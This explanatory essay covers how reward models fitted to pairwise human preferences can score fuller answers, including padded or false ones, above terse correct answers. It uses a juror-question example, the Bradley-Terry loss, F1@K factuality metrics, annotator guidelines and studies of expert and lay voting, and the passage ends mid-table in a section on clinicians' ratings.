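# Why reward models trained on human comparisons can score a fuller answer above a terse correct one

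## How comparisons between two answers become a score

A reward model assigns a single number, or score, to an answer to a given question. Developers fit it to records of which answers people prefer, then use its scores to train the language models that the public uses. Each record, called a pairwise preference, shows which of two answers to the same question an annotator (a person who compares or rates answers) chose. The method suits tasks for which nobody can write an exact test of a good answer, such as giving much of the advice in medicine and law.

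Two answers to a medical or legal question can reach the same correct conclusion, but a terse answer states almost nothing else, while a fuller one adds reasons, conditions, exceptions or background. Annotators who see the two side by side tend to choose the fuller one, and the reward model then scores it higher. The extra material sometimes justifies the higher score, since an exception can change what a client should do, but it can also be padding or false. Because of how annotators' votes are converted into a score, the score alone does not distinguish these cases.

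### Collecting the votes and training on them

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the procedure into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly.

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) describes an early version. The team took posts from Reddit, gathered several summaries of each (from the current policy, its starting version, the original reference summaries and other baselines) and asked people to pick the better of two. They trained a reward model to predict the log odds that people would pick a given summary as the better one. They then trained the policy using that output as the reward, and could repeat the process with new summaries.

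In the last step, developers usually subtract a penalty from the score that grows as the policy drifts from its starting model. Zhao (2026) explains in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the statistical reason for this penalty is to keep the policy near the kind of answer on which the reward model had data. Training against the score still changes how a policy writes.

Preference training is now one of several training stages. Lambert places it between instruction tuning and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, and says it mainly teaches style and preferences that are hard to quantify. It is much easier to write a program that checks a one-word legal conclusion against an answer key than one that judges whether a second sentence helped the person who asked.

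Annotators are asked to compare answers rather than write ideal ones because, as Lambert notes, telling a good answer from a bad one is easier than writing a good one. Comparing can also be easier than grading each answer separately. Zhao points out that a rater who could not choose between a grade of 7.3 and one of 8.1 may still be confident about which of two answers is better. Many interfaces also ask how strong the preference is, commonly on a five-point scale from "A much better" through a tie to "B much better", though some early work used eight points, which rules out ties. Most developers then discard the strength and keep only the direction, so an annotator who finds the fuller answer slightly better and one who finds it far better leave identical records. Meta did use the strength for Llama 2, requiring a larger score difference for a stronger preference, but according to Lambert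 the Llama 3 team dropped this requirement after seeing diminishing gains from it at scale.

Lambert also notes that the chosen answer in a record is only the better of the two, and is often not correct, since both may be wrong.

### The Bradley–Terry formula

To build a reward model, developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that converts its internal state at the end of the answer into one number, written r. They then need a rule that connects two such numbers to a choice. The Bradley–Terry model supplies it, and Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, describes it as dominant in current practice:

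P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

An S-shaped curve converts the score of A minus the score of B into the probability that a person prefers A. Equal scores give 50 percent. A gap of 1 in favour of A gives 73 percent, a gap of 2 gives 88 percent and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent. If the gap favours B, the same percentages apply to B.

Ernst Zermelo studied this rule in the 1920s, Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry presented it in 1952, and the Elo ratings of chess players use the same formula on a different scale. In an equivalent version, every answer has a positive strength, and its chance of winning is its strength divided by the sum of the two answers' strengths. An answer of strength 4 therefore has a four in five chance of beating an answer of strength 1. The score r is the logarithm of an answer's strength.

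Zhao treats the formula as a local approximation, so using it doesn't require believing that human judgement works this way. Zhao lists ambiguity, fatigue, the task instructions, the rater's expertise and disagreement about values as influences on actual labels. The formula combines the effects of all of these into one probability.

Fitting the model means choosing its parameters so that the choices people made come out as probable as possible. For each record the training loss is

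loss = -ln(1/(1+exp(-(r(chosen)-r(rejected)))))

which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the annotator's actual choice. If the model scored the chosen answer 3 points above the other, the loss is 0.05. If it scored them equally, the loss is 0.69. If it put the rejected answer 3 points ahead, the loss is 3.05. Training lowers the average over all records, and each record pushes the gap with a force equal to the probability that the model had given to the opposite choice. A vote that the model expected therefore changes little, and a surprising vote changes a lot.

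Some developers skip the separate reward model and use direct preference optimisation. They take the policy's log-probability for an answer, subtract the starting model's, multiply the difference by a constant, and use the result in place of r. They then train the policy on the same loss, so the votes enter the calculation in the same way.

### Three answers to a question about jurors

The example throughout is the question "Must jurors be excused after seeing pre-trial publicity?" *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (Franzone, Noël and colleagues, 2026) uses this question and the first two answers below to illustrate the comparisons in its legal dataset. The third answer is invented.

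| Answer | Text |
|---|---|
| Terse, correct | "No." |
| Fuller, correct | "No. Judges can usually address prejudice through directions to the jury." |
| Fuller, wrong | "Yes. A juror who has read about the case can no longer be impartial, so the judge must discharge that juror and seat a replacement." |

Franzone and colleagues rank the fuller correct answer above the terse one. A language model assigned the labels, and a fixed rule combined them into rankings. No humans voted, so the vote counts from here on are illustrative too.

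Suppose that 100 annotators compare the terse answer with the fuller correct one, and that 80 choose the fuller. Write P for the probability that the reward model gives to the fuller answer winning. Its average loss over the 100 records is

-0.8 ln(P) - 0.2 ln(1-P)

and this is smallest when P equals 0.8, the share of the votes. To find the gap that produces P = 0.8, turn the Bradley–Terry formula around:

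r(fuller) - r(terse) = ln(0.8/0.2) = ln 4 = 1.39

If a reward model could assign any gap to this pair, training would bring the gap to 1.39, where the average loss is lowest, at 0.50. The average loss is 0.69 at a gap of zero and 0.65 at a gap of 3, where the model gives a very low probability to the choice of the 20 annotators who preferred "No." The best gap is 0.41 for 60 votes in 100, 2.20 for 90 and 4.60 for 99. A unanimous vote has no best finite gap, since a larger one always lowers the loss a little further. Lambert mentions that developers commonly train on the data for only one pass, to avoid overfitting.

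Real datasets usually contain a few votes on each of many pairs, rather than 100 votes on one pair, and a single set of parameters has to fit them all. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as statistical aggregation over similar examples. If fuller answers beat terse ones in four out of five comparisons that resemble the juror pair, the model can learn a gap near 1.39 for the juror pair even though no annotator saw it. This makes a reward model usable on new questions, but it also means that a legal answer's score may depend mostly on how people voted on other questions.

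### A vote share without a reason

Two groups of 100 annotators could both favor the fuller answer by 80 votes to 20, but for different reasons. In the first group, 80 people understand that directions to the jury are the usual remedy and value being told so, while 20 want a quick answer and choose "No." In the second, 60 people pick the longer answer without reading closely, and the other 40 toss a coin, which adds about 20 votes for the fuller answer. The loss is the same function of the scores for both groups, so the fitted gap is 1.39 either way, and no one could tell from this gap alone which group had voted.

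Wang and colleagues describe a judgement as a weighted sum of qualities such as factual accuracy, politeness and length, with weights that change from one comparison to the next. The training loss includes the final choice but not the qualities or their weights. In a medical example from Zhao, a rater prefers a cautious answer that acknowledges uncertainty to a shorter one that leaves out a critical caveat. Nobody can tell from that choice alone how much the rater values caution or brevity, or which of two longer answers they would choose. Many comparisons together can narrow this down if they vary the qualities separately, which they don't do when the careful answer is nearly always the longer one.

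The third juror answer is fuller but wrong. If another 100 annotators compare it with "No." and 60 choose the wrong answer, perhaps because it sounds like the work of someone who knows court procedure, the formula converts those votes into a gap of 0.41, just as it converted 80 votes into 1.39. It doesn't take into account which answer is correct. With the terse answer at 0, the fuller wrong answer scores 0.41 and the fuller correct one scores 1.39, so a model that fits these votes perfectly scores a false answer above a true one.

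The scores also predict the result of a comparison nobody has made, between the two fuller answers. The gap between their scores is 1.39 - 0.41 = 0.98, so the model predicts that 73 annotators in 100 would choose the correct one. The actual figure could well be higher, because one answer begins with "No" and the other with "Yes", and seeing them contradict each other may prompt an annotator to look up the rule. If 95 in 100 chose the correct answer, the gap would have to be 2.94, but no three scores can have gaps of 1.39, 0.41 and 2.94 at once. With 100 votes on each pair, the best compromise predicts 88, 52 and 87 votes where the actual counts are 80, 60 and 95. A single score per answer can't represent an error that annotators notice in one comparison and miss in another.

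Newer, generative reward models write a critique of both answers before naming the better one, and developers often train them by rewarding the right choice. With only two possible choices, though, a model can be right for a poor reason. On a set of human comparisons, Wang and colleagues found flawed critiques behind 26 percent of the correct choices made by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and 34 percent of those made by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both models from 2025. They judged each critique by how well it agreed with one a human had written, so some of the "flawed" critiques may have given sound reasons that the human left out. Even if many did, a correct choice is weak evidence that the model's reasoning was sound.

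### Scores have no zero point

The Bradley–Terry formula uses the difference between two scores and nothing else about them. Add some amount c to the score of every answer to one question, and the difference stays as it was:

(r(A)+c) - (r(B)+c) = r(A) - r(B)

Zhao proves the general version, in which c can differ from question to question. Adding c changes neither the predicted votes nor the training loss, so the juror answers could score 0, 0.41 and 1.39, or 7, 7.41 and 8.39, or -20, -19.59 and -18.61, and fit the votes equally well. A trained network will end up with some level for each question, but the comparisons don't determine which.

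When one answer outscores another to the same question, the model predicts that more than half of annotators would choose it over the other. The absolute value of a reward has no probabilistic meaning, as Roitman notes, so a score of 8.39 does not show that an answer is good or correct. It also does not show that an answer about jurors with that score is better than an answer about drug dosage that scores 3.2, because no annotator ever compared answers to two different questions.

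The size of the gap between two scores matters because it sets the predicted vote shares. Doubling all the scores would widen the gap of 1.39 to 2.77 and raise the predicted share for the fuller correct answer from 80 to 94 percent, which would no longer match the votes. Zhao therefore recommends testing a reward model on comparisons kept out of its training, to see how often it ranks each pair as people did and whether its predicted percentages match the real ones. Both tests measure agreement with annotators, so a reward model that scored the invented answer 0.41 above "No." would pass them if 60 in 100 of the new annotators made the same mistake.

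## Correctness, completeness, context and usefulness

An annotator who chooses the fuller answer about jurors over "No." may think that it is more complete, that it explains more, or that it would better help someone decide what to do. These judgements can favour different answers.

An answer is correct if its conclusion and other claims are true, so "No." is a fully correct answer to the juror question. A complete answer contains everything the question calls for, including any qualification that would change what the asker should do. Context is true, relevant information that goes beyond the direct answer and helps the asker understand or apply it. Usefulness is how much the answer helps the asker understand or decide. It depends on correctness and completeness but also on the asker's needs, so an answer that helps one person can be useless to another.

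Length is a count of words, and is distinct from correctness, completeness, context and usefulness. Padding lengthens an answer without making it more complete or adding context, such as a restated question, a repeated point or a true but irrelevant remark. Whether a sentence is context or padding depends on the question. A line on the history of juries is context for a student who asks why lay people decide criminal cases, but padding for a lawyer who asks about one juror.

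Completeness and context are harder to tell apart. One test is whether leaving a sentence out would lead the asker to do the wrong thing, which makes the answer incomplete, or only to understand it less well, which makes the sentence context. By this test, the sentence about directions to the jury is context for a newspaper reader, but arguably part of a complete answer for a defence lawyer deciding what to request from the judge.

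### Four hard cases

A true answer can mislead. "No" is true because exposure to publicity does not by itself require a judge to excuse a juror. But judges do excuse jurors who cannot set aside what they have read, and someone told only "No" may wrongly conclude that publicity never disqualifies a juror. The fuller correct answer is a little better because the word "usually" hints at an exception, but it is still incomplete because it doesn't state the exception. In medicine, this kind of omission can be dangerous. "Yes" is a true answer for most adults who ask whether they can take ibuprofen for back pain, but it is harmful for a woman in the last months of pregnancy.

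True background can also be irrelevant. Suppose an answer reads, "No. Jury trials go back to medieval England, and the United States still uses them for serious crimes." This is correct but no more complete than "No." alone, yet a grader who counted true claims would score it much higher.

A correct conclusion can rest on a wrong reason, as in "No, because a judge cannot remove a juror once the trial has started." Judges can remove jurors during a trial. The error doesn't harm a reader who needs only the conclusion, but one who remembers the reason will get other cases wrong, such as whether a judge can remove a juror who talks to a witness mid-trial. A program that checks only the conclusion against an answer key would give this answer the same grade as "No."

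Some askers want only one word. A court clerk filling in a yes-or-no box has no use for a sentence about directions. *How do Large Language Models Navigate Conflicts between Honesty and Helpfulness?* (Liu, Sumers and colleagues, 2024) gives the everyday example of people who are asked the time, who often round it to a multiple of five minutes but give the exact time to someone setting a watch. A person can often see which kind of asker they are answering, but a reward model usually has only the text of the question. If the clerk and the lawyer type the same words, each answer gets the same score whichever of them asked.

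### Truth, and relevance to a decision

The philosopher of language Paul Grice drew similar distinctions when he proposed that people in conversation follow a set of maxims, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* groups under four headings. Quantity requires a speaker to be as informative as the conversation needs, and no more. Quality requires the speaker to try to say what is true, Relation requires them to be relevant, and Manner requires them to be clear.

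The first half of Grice's maxim of Quantity, to say as much as is needed, explains how a true "No." misleads. Listeners assume that a cooperative speaker has followed it, so they take silence about exceptions to mean that there are none. Padding breaks the second half, to say no more than is needed. Grice calls this half disputable in a passage reproduced in *logic and conversation* (2020), a blog of reading notes, because saying too much may not be a failure of cooperation. Padding can still do harm, since a reader may assume that a detail is there because it matters.

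The maxims can also conflict. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, a speaker may have to choose between telling listeners less than they want and telling them something without enough evidence. A lawyer who is sure of a rule but not of its exceptions faces this choice, and an answer that covers the exceptions is more likely to contain an error.

A statement can be informative without being relevant, so relevance needs its own measure. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (2021) uses the example of a friend about to cross a road. Without some notion of relevance, mentioning a passing cloud would be as informative as mentioning an incoming car. The difference lies in how each remark bears on the friend's decision. *Reconciling Truthfulness and Relevance as Epistemic and Decision-Theoretic Utility* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2023) defines truthfulness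 by a statement's effect on the listener's beliefs and relevance by its effect on the listener's actions. In its experiments, people pursued both, and when the two conflicted they traded one off against the other by degrees rather than simply putting truth first.

Liu and colleagues tested language models on a game in which the model is a guide who knows what each feature of a mushroom is worth, and a tourist has to pick one of three mushrooms. If spots are worth one point, "Spots are +1" is true and helpful. "Spots are +2" is false but leads the tourist to the same good mushroom, and "Red is 0" is true but unhelpful. They tested two of the models before and after preference training, which made both more truthful and more helpful. Asking models to reason before answering often made them more helpful but less truthful. The models are from 2023 and early 2024, so the numbers are dated, but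 the results show that truthfulness and helpfulness can rise together or move in opposite directions.

In this game, the helpfulness of a statement is the average value of what the listener does after hearing it:

helpfulness = sum over actions of (chance that the listener takes the action × value of the action)

The same formula applies to the juror answers. Suppose a lawyer can ask for the juror's discharge, ask for a direction to the jury, or do nothing. The direction is the right step and is worth 1, and the other two are worth 0. A lawyer with no answer to go on picks each option a third of the time, for an average value of 0.33. The answer "No." rules out the discharge, so the lawyer picks between the other two, for an average of 0.5. The fuller correct answer points to the direction and is worth 1. The fuller wrong answer leads the lawyer to ask for a discharge and is worth 0, which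 is less than the 0.33 for having no answer.

For the clerk filling in a yes-or-no box, "No." and the fuller correct answer are both worth 1 point, and the wrong answer is worth 0. The extra sentence in the fuller answer adds half a point for the lawyer but nothing for the clerk, even though it is equally true and equally long for both.

### More claims, more errors

A more complete answer is less likely to be entirely correct, because each added claim could be wrong. If each claim is true with probability 0.98, independently of the others, an answer with n claims has a 0.98^n chance of containing no errors.

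| Claims in the answer | Chance that all are true | Average number of true claims | Average number of false claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 5 | 90% | 4.9 | 0.10 |
| 15 | 74% | 14.7 | 0.30 |
| 23 | 63% | 22.5 | 0.46 |

The last row is a realistic size. *VeriFastScore* (2025) reports that an average answer of 14 sentences yielded 23 claims that could be checked.

If each claim has an independent 98 percent chance of being true, an answer with fifteen claims contains an error about a quarter of the time, compared with one time in fifty for an answer with a single claim. The longer answer also contains, on average, fifteen times as many true claims. If the question calls for five of those claims, the single-claim answer is incomplete even if its claim is true. To be free of error as often as the single-claim answer, the longer answer would need each of its claims to be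 true 99.87 percent of the time.

Real claims are not independent. If an answer applies the wrong country's law, most of its claims may be false together. In the extreme case, fifteen claims that each have a 98 percent chance of being true are either all true or all false. The answer is then free of error 98 percent of the time, and the average number of true claims is still 14.7. But the extra claims may be harder to get right than the conclusion. If the conclusion has a 98 percent chance of being true and the other fourteen claims each have a 90 percent chance, independently, the whole answer is free of error only 22 percent of the time.

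The count also gives all errors equal weight. A wrong date and a wrong dose are each one error, though only the wrong dose is likely to hurt anyone.

### F1@K: one number for both

Researchers who use automated grading for long answers usually want to reward true claims and penalize false ones. A common measure is F1@K. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) give its formula in *VERISCORE* and credit the measure to SAFE, an earlier fact-checking system. Their system, VeriScore, uses a language model to extract the checkable claims from an answer, runs each claim as a Google query, and uses a language model to decide whether the search results support the claim.

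Write C for the number of claims extracted and S for the number supported. Precision is the share of the claims that have support, and recall compares the number supported with a target, K:

precision = S/C

recall = S/K, or 1 if S is larger than K

F1@K = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

If no claim has support, the score is 0. Song and colleagues set K to the median number of claims across all the models' answers for each kind of task, then average the scores over many questions.

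On a reasonable count, the three juror answers contain one, two and three claims, so the median gives K = 2. "No." counts as one claim when read with the question. With a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, it scores 0.67. The fuller correct answer scores 1. All three claims in the fuller wrong answer are false, so it scores 0. This is the sensible ranking, but a reward model that fitted the invented votes from the previous section would not produce it.

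With longer answers and a higher target, the results are less comfortable. Take K = 10:

| Answer | Claims | Supported | Precision | Recall | F1@10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terse, correct | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.18 |
| Fuller, one unsupported claim | 15 | 14 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| Fuller, mostly unsupported | 15 | 3 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.24 |

An answer with twelve unsupported claims out of fifteen scores higher than a correct "No." Simplifying the formula shows why. For an answer with S supported claims out of C, F1@K equals 2S/(C+K) as long as S is no more than K. Below that target, adding a claim raises the expected score whenever its chance of being supported is greater than half the current score. Half the current score is 0.09 for the terse answer in the table, so a guess with a one in ten chance of being supported is worth adding. A claim never needs better than even odds before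 the target is reached. Once an answer has reached the target with every claim supported, its score is 1 and a further guess can only lower it.

A true claim never lowers the score, even if it is irrelevant to the question. The sentence about medieval England would count for as much as the one about directions to the jury. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) adds a separate check on helpfulness so that a model can't do well with accurate but irrelevant answers. It also replaces recall with the number of supported claims, on the ground that K is a "semi-arbitrary constant" and a poor estimate of how many claims an answer ought to contain. That objection is strong, because the median length of other answers doesn't show how many claims a particular question needs. A yes-or-no question about jurors needs fewer than a request for a history of the jury. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) still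 uses the measure that includes recall as its main metric, though, and treats the recall half as a measure of helpfulness.

Precision has problems too. In a test by Song and colleagues, annotators compared 320 claims with search results and found support for 55 percent. Only 2.8 percent contradicted the evidence, and the other 42 percent were inconclusive. VeriScore counts both contradicted and inconclusive claims as unsupported, so a precision of 0.55 does not mean that 45 percent of the claims are false. In a specialist field, a true claim could easily count against an answer because the evidence may be in textbooks or case reports that a search snippet doesn't show. VeriScore also ignores advice, because advice is not a checkable fact. "See a doctor if the fever lasts more than three days" may be the most useful sentence in a medical answer, but it would add nothing to the score.

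### Four sets of instructions for annotators

Human annotators don't use a formula, but they often have written instructions, and these define a better answer in different ways.

Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) told annotators for NVIDIA's *HelpSteer2-Preference* dataset to prioritise following the question's instructions, then correctness, then formatting, then clarity. Annotators had to count misleading or incomplete answers as less correct than complete ones. For clarity, they were to favour helpful explanation and penalise irrelevant extras. If two answers tied on everything else, they were to prefer the shorter one.

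Under these rules, the fuller correct answer can beat "No." in two ways. An annotator who thinks "No." is incomplete must mark it down for correctness, and one who thinks it complete can still prefer the explanation for its clarity. "No." wins only if the fuller answer's second sentence adds nothing. The instructions also use "correct" to cover completeness, so an annotator who calls the fuller answer more correct may have found an error in the other one or only an omission. Two of the four worked examples in the published guidelines also explain the preference partly by the additional information in the better answer.

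Five months later, *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) explicitly combined correctness and completeness in a single five-point rating. An answer gets the top mark if it contains nothing false and lacks no necessary detail, and either fault can drop it to the middle of the scale. Annotators tick separate boxes for incorrect information and missing key information, but their preference between the two answers combines these faults again. Length by itself should not affect the ranking. An answer that is too short loses marks for what it lacks, and one that is too long loses marks for clarity if the extra material is irrelevant. In a tie, annotators should slightly prefer the shorter answer.

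The HelpSteer3 guidelines also require annotators to weigh errors by their impact. In their example, someone asks who won the Euro 2024 football tournament. An answer that names Spain but gets the date and city wrong ranks above one that names England and gets both right, because the asker wanted to know the winner. This is a better rule than counting errors, and it is the right one for medical and legal questions. But annotators had to skip any request for medical, legal, financial or insurance advice. The juror question might have passed as general information, but "Should I ask the judge to remove this juror?" would not. A reward model trained on this data could therefore apply the rule to legal advice only by generalizing from other subjects.

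In *RAG-QA Arena*, Han, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had annotators put truthfulness first when comparing model answers, written from retrieved documents, with human-written ones. If only one answer was entirely truthful, it won. If both contained something untruthful, the one with less of it won. The amount of truthful or helpful information decided the winner only if both were entirely truthful.

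Fuller answers still do well under this strict rule. Suppose a terse answer makes one claim and a fuller one makes fifteen, each claim is true with probability 0.98, and annotators catch every error, which in practice they don't. The fuller answer has no errors 74 percent of the time. It then wins because it is more informative, or because the terse answer is wrong. The terse answer wins nearly all of the remaining 26 percent of comparisons. A reward model that could not spot the errors itself would learn a reward gap of about ln(74/26) = 1.05 in favour of fuller answers, even though the annotators put truth first and made no mistakes.

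Han and colleagues told annotators to treat information as untruthful if they found it hard to determine whether it was true, and noted that the cause is often too little context in the answer. One example in their guidelines compares two answers about what cooks in past centuries did with egg whites. They call the answer in full sentences more trustworthy than a list of fragments that are hard to understand without context, but they still rate the list, which contains more uses, as slightly better. An annotator who can't confirm the point about directions to the jury would have to count it against the fuller answer. But a bare "No." gives the annotator nothing to check, so it could also count as untruthful.

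In *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023) say that a bare answer can fall short even when it is exactly what the question requested. Their annotators received separate definitions of usefulness, relevance, truthfulness, groundedness (support from reliable sources and sound reasoning), thoroughness and clarity. One example under usefulness is the question of how many trees it takes to produce enough oxygen for a person. A number would technically answer it, but a useful answer also shows the calculation, from how much oxygen a person needs to how much a tree produces. This makes sense because a reader can check a calculation but not a bare number. By the same reasoning, the fuller correct answer about jurors is better than "No." because it indicates why excusing the juror is usually unnecessary. The definition of relevance warns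 against long, rambling answers, but one extra sentence doesn't make an answer long or rambling.

Under all four sets of instructions, the fuller correct answer ranks above the fuller wrong one, and the results are mostly the same for the other two pairs from the previous section. They differ more on a fourth invented answer, which gives the right conclusion and remedy but ends with a false remark: "No. Judges can usually address prejudice through directions to the jury, and newspapers may not report on a case before the trial."

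| Instructions | "No." or the fuller correct answer | "No." or the fuller wrong answer | "No." or the fuller answer with a false remark |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Fuller, unless the extra sentence adds nothing | "No.", by the widest margin | Unclear, since the omission and the false remark both count against correctness |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | Fuller if the remedy is key information or makes the answer clearer, otherwise "No." | "No." | Fuller, if the missing remedy matters more than the remark |
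| Han and colleagues | Fuller, if the annotator can verify it | "No." | "No." |
| Rosset and colleagues | Fuller | "No." on truthfulness | Fuller on usefulness, "No." on truthfulness |

The definitions from Rosset and colleagues do not rank the qualities against each other, so in the last column the annotator has to decide which matters more. With K = 2, the fuller answer there has two supported claims out of three and gets an F1@K of 0.80, against 0.67 for "No." That ranking seems right for a lawyer who needs the remedy and doesn't care about newspapers, but it is badly wrong for a journalist who wants to know what the paper may print.

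Adding "Answer yes or no" to the question should make "No." beat the fuller correct answer in both NVIDIA projects, which give great weight to following such requests. The ranking rules in *RAG-QA Arena* have no separate step for this, and an annotator who followed them literally would still choose the answer with more information. If the asker wanted one word but didn't say so, no set of instructions would help, because the annotator couldn't know.

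## What expert and lay annotators reward, and what they miss

Whatever instructions annotators receive, they may prefer fuller answers because these help more, giving the remedy, exception or reason that a terse answer leaves out. Or fuller answers may just look better to someone who cannot check them. A newspaper reader comparing the juror answers can see that one mentions directions to the jury, but can't tell whether judges really rely on such directions.

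These explanations lead to different predictions. If fuller answers win because they are more helpful, annotators who know the field should favour them at least as strongly as those who don't, and irrelevant or false additions should gain no votes. If fuller answers win because they look better, expertise should weaken the preference, and worthless additions should gain votes too. Both explanations may apply to the same vote, so the human studies can at best show how much each one matters, and for which annotators.

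### The reasons annotators give

Xu, Song and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, hired 13 experts in biology, physics, chemistry, economics, law, technology and history, each with at least a bachelor's degree in the field. The experts compared 140 pairs of answers to questions from two Reddit forums, spent 15 to 30 minutes on each question and wrote a paragraph to justify each choice. In some fields several experts judged the same pairs, for a total of 260 judgements. About half of the pairs had one answer written by a person and one by OpenAI's GPT-3, and the rest had two written by people.

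The team then compared 50 of the experts' justifications with 50 from crowdworkers, who do small tasks online and usually have no training in the field. They had judged answers for WebGPT, an early OpenAI system that answered questions from web pages. Experts mentioned factual accuracy in 36 of their justifications, and crowdworkers in 20 of theirs. Completeness decided the choice in 12 of the experts' justifications and 6 of the crowdworkers'. Crowdworkers more often decided on conciseness, or on whether an answer gave specific details. The most common deciding reason, equally frequent in both groups, was that one answer was easier to understand.

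The experts, who were better able to check the answers, asked for completeness more often than the crowdworkers, some of whom wanted shorter answers. So a preference for fuller answers is not simply a lay error. The comparison is rough, because the two groups judged different questions and answers from different models. The experts also had to justify every choice and wrote about three times as much, which gave them more room to mention any criterion. That could explain part of the gap in how often the groups mentioned accuracy and completeness, but not why crowdworkers mentioned conciseness more often in shorter comments.

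The experts also tended to prefer longer answers, choosing the longer one in 68 percent of 129 pairs. A GPT-3 model that Xu and colleagues trained on human comparisons predicted the experts' choices hardly better than length did, at 69 percent, and the experts agreed with each other only about 80 percent of the time. In the WebGPT comparisons, crowdworkers chose the longer answer 52 percent of the time when one answer was human-written and 57 percent when both came from a model. Some of the experts' 68 percent probably comes from history, where the human answers averaged 356 words, far longer than GPT-3's, and won about three quarters of the time, possibly because they were better history.

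Experts can also give an answer undeserved credit for completeness. In one comparison, the question was why people go bald on top of the head but not at the sides. The expert preferred an answer that gave both a hormonal cause and an environmental one, sun exposure, to an answer that gave a single theory. But in the same justification, the expert attributed 95 percent of balding to androgenetic alopecia, the inherited, hormone-driven kind. If that figure is right, sun exposure explains few cases at most, even though including it helped the answer win.

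### Length, content and citations in the votes

The reasons annotators give for their votes may not be the ones that decided them. With larger collections of votes, researchers can instead measure features of the answers and estimate how strongly each one is associated with winning.

*SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on long answers to scientific questions. The 102 researchers in the first phase had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers. Both answers in a pair drew on the same retrieved papers. *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu et al., 2025) collected about 12,000 votes from members of the public on answers by models that search the web. Both studies added features such as length to the Bradley–Terry model. Each feature's coefficient is the amount that a one-unit difference in the feature, on a normalised scale, adds to the gap between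 the two scores.

| Feature of the answer | Miroyan and colleagues, public voters | Zhao and colleagues, researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Greater length | 0.334 | 0.141 |
| More citations | 0.209 | 0.039 |
| More citations that support the claim | 0.285 | 0.155 |
| More citations that do not support it | 0.273 for irrelevant ones, no significant effect for contradicting ones | -0.154 for both kinds together |

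Researchers favoured length less than the public did, as the "looks better" explanation predicts. If two answers would otherwise split the vote evenly, the public's coefficient of 0.334 gives the longer one 58 votes in 100, while the researchers' coefficient of 0.141 gives it 54.

In the bottom row, members of the public rewarded an irrelevant citation almost as much as one that backed the claim, so the mere presence of a citation seems to have helped. Among researchers, answers lost votes when a citation did not support the claim. If lawyers judge citations as these researchers did, an invented case citation after the sentence on directions to the jury might gain votes from newspaper readers but lose them among lawyers.

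The two projects used different questions as well as different voters, and Zhao and colleagues also removed headings, bold type and similar formatting from the answers. Each team put its features on its own scale and used language models, not people, to determine which citations supported which claims. Scaling does not easily explain why the sign changed for unsupported citations, but the exact ratios are not very reliable.

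The public's preference for longer answers was weaker when people asked for a simple fact. For these questions, Miroyan and colleagues found a length coefficient of 0.156, less than half the overall value. Zhao and colleagues examined 100 comparisons in which researchers had rejected both answers or voted against one of the top three models. Common faults included giving only headlines without mechanisms, context or quantities, and going off on tangents and missing the question.

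A longer answer usually says more, so a coefficient for length may really measure content. Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, tried to separate the two in 12,249 of the researchers' votes. They used a language model to estimate how much of each answer's meaning had no match in the other answer, and called this unique content. They estimated the effects of length, unique content and citations together, and reported how much an answer's chance of winning changed when each rose by one standard deviation.

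| Feature | 12,249 votes from Zhao and colleagues | 169 votes on ResearchQA answers |
|---|---|---|
| Length | -1.2 points, not significant | +21.4 points |
| Unique content | +4.2 points | Not significant |
| Number of citations | -3.5 points | -6.5 points |
| Variety of sources cited | +1.8 points | +11.7 points |

In the larger set, length had no clear effect once the analysis included content and citations, which suggests the researchers were voting for what the extra words contained. But the measure of unique content doesn't account for truth or relevance. The fuller wrong answer about jurors would score higher on it than "No.", and so would an irrelevant paragraph on medieval juries.

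The smaller set, from a collection of research questions called ResearchQA, gives the opposite result. It has only 169 comparisons, all between the same two models. If one model wrote both longer and better answers, the estimated effect of length would include everything else that made them better, because Hou and colleagues had no separate term for which model wrote which answer. The larger set covers 23 models and deserves more weight. The ResearchQA voters, who had PhD-level training, did penalise answers whose in-text citations didn't match the reference list, by 10.1 points. An annotator can spot that kind of fault by reading the answer, without knowing the subject.

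These estimates are all correlations. To measure a citation's own effect, researchers would have to add one to an otherwise identical answer and see whether the votes change. Hou and colleagues ran a similar test by corrupting the reference lists of answers and leaving the text alone, but only language models judged the results. Wrong publication years and scrambled titles made all four models less likely to prefer an answer, by about 6 to 20 points.

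### Clinicians' votes beside their own ratings

Medicine provides a more direct test, because clinicians in one large project both compared answers and rated them. *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026) analysed 26,804 comparisons by more than 736 clinicians in over 28 countries. The clinicians read anonymous answers from 13 language models to clinical questions, many of which were short patient cases. They picked the better of two answers and also rated answers from -2 to +2 on several criteria. Accuracy covered the facts and agreement with current guidelines, and harmlessness covered dangerous recommendations. A rating of -1 or below meant a clinically meaningful fault.

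For 5,168 of the comparisons, the data include the same clinician's ratings of both answers. The team reports that the chosen answer was rated less accurate than the rejected one in 2.1 percent of these comparisons, and no more accurate in 39.0 percent. So the two answers tied on accuracy in 36.9 percent, and the chosen answer was rated more accurate in the remaining 61.0 percent.

| Criterion | Chosen answer had the higher rating | Tie | Chosen answer had the lower rating |
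|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.0% | 36.9% | 2.1% |
| Harmlessness | 54.0% | 42.0% | 4.0% |

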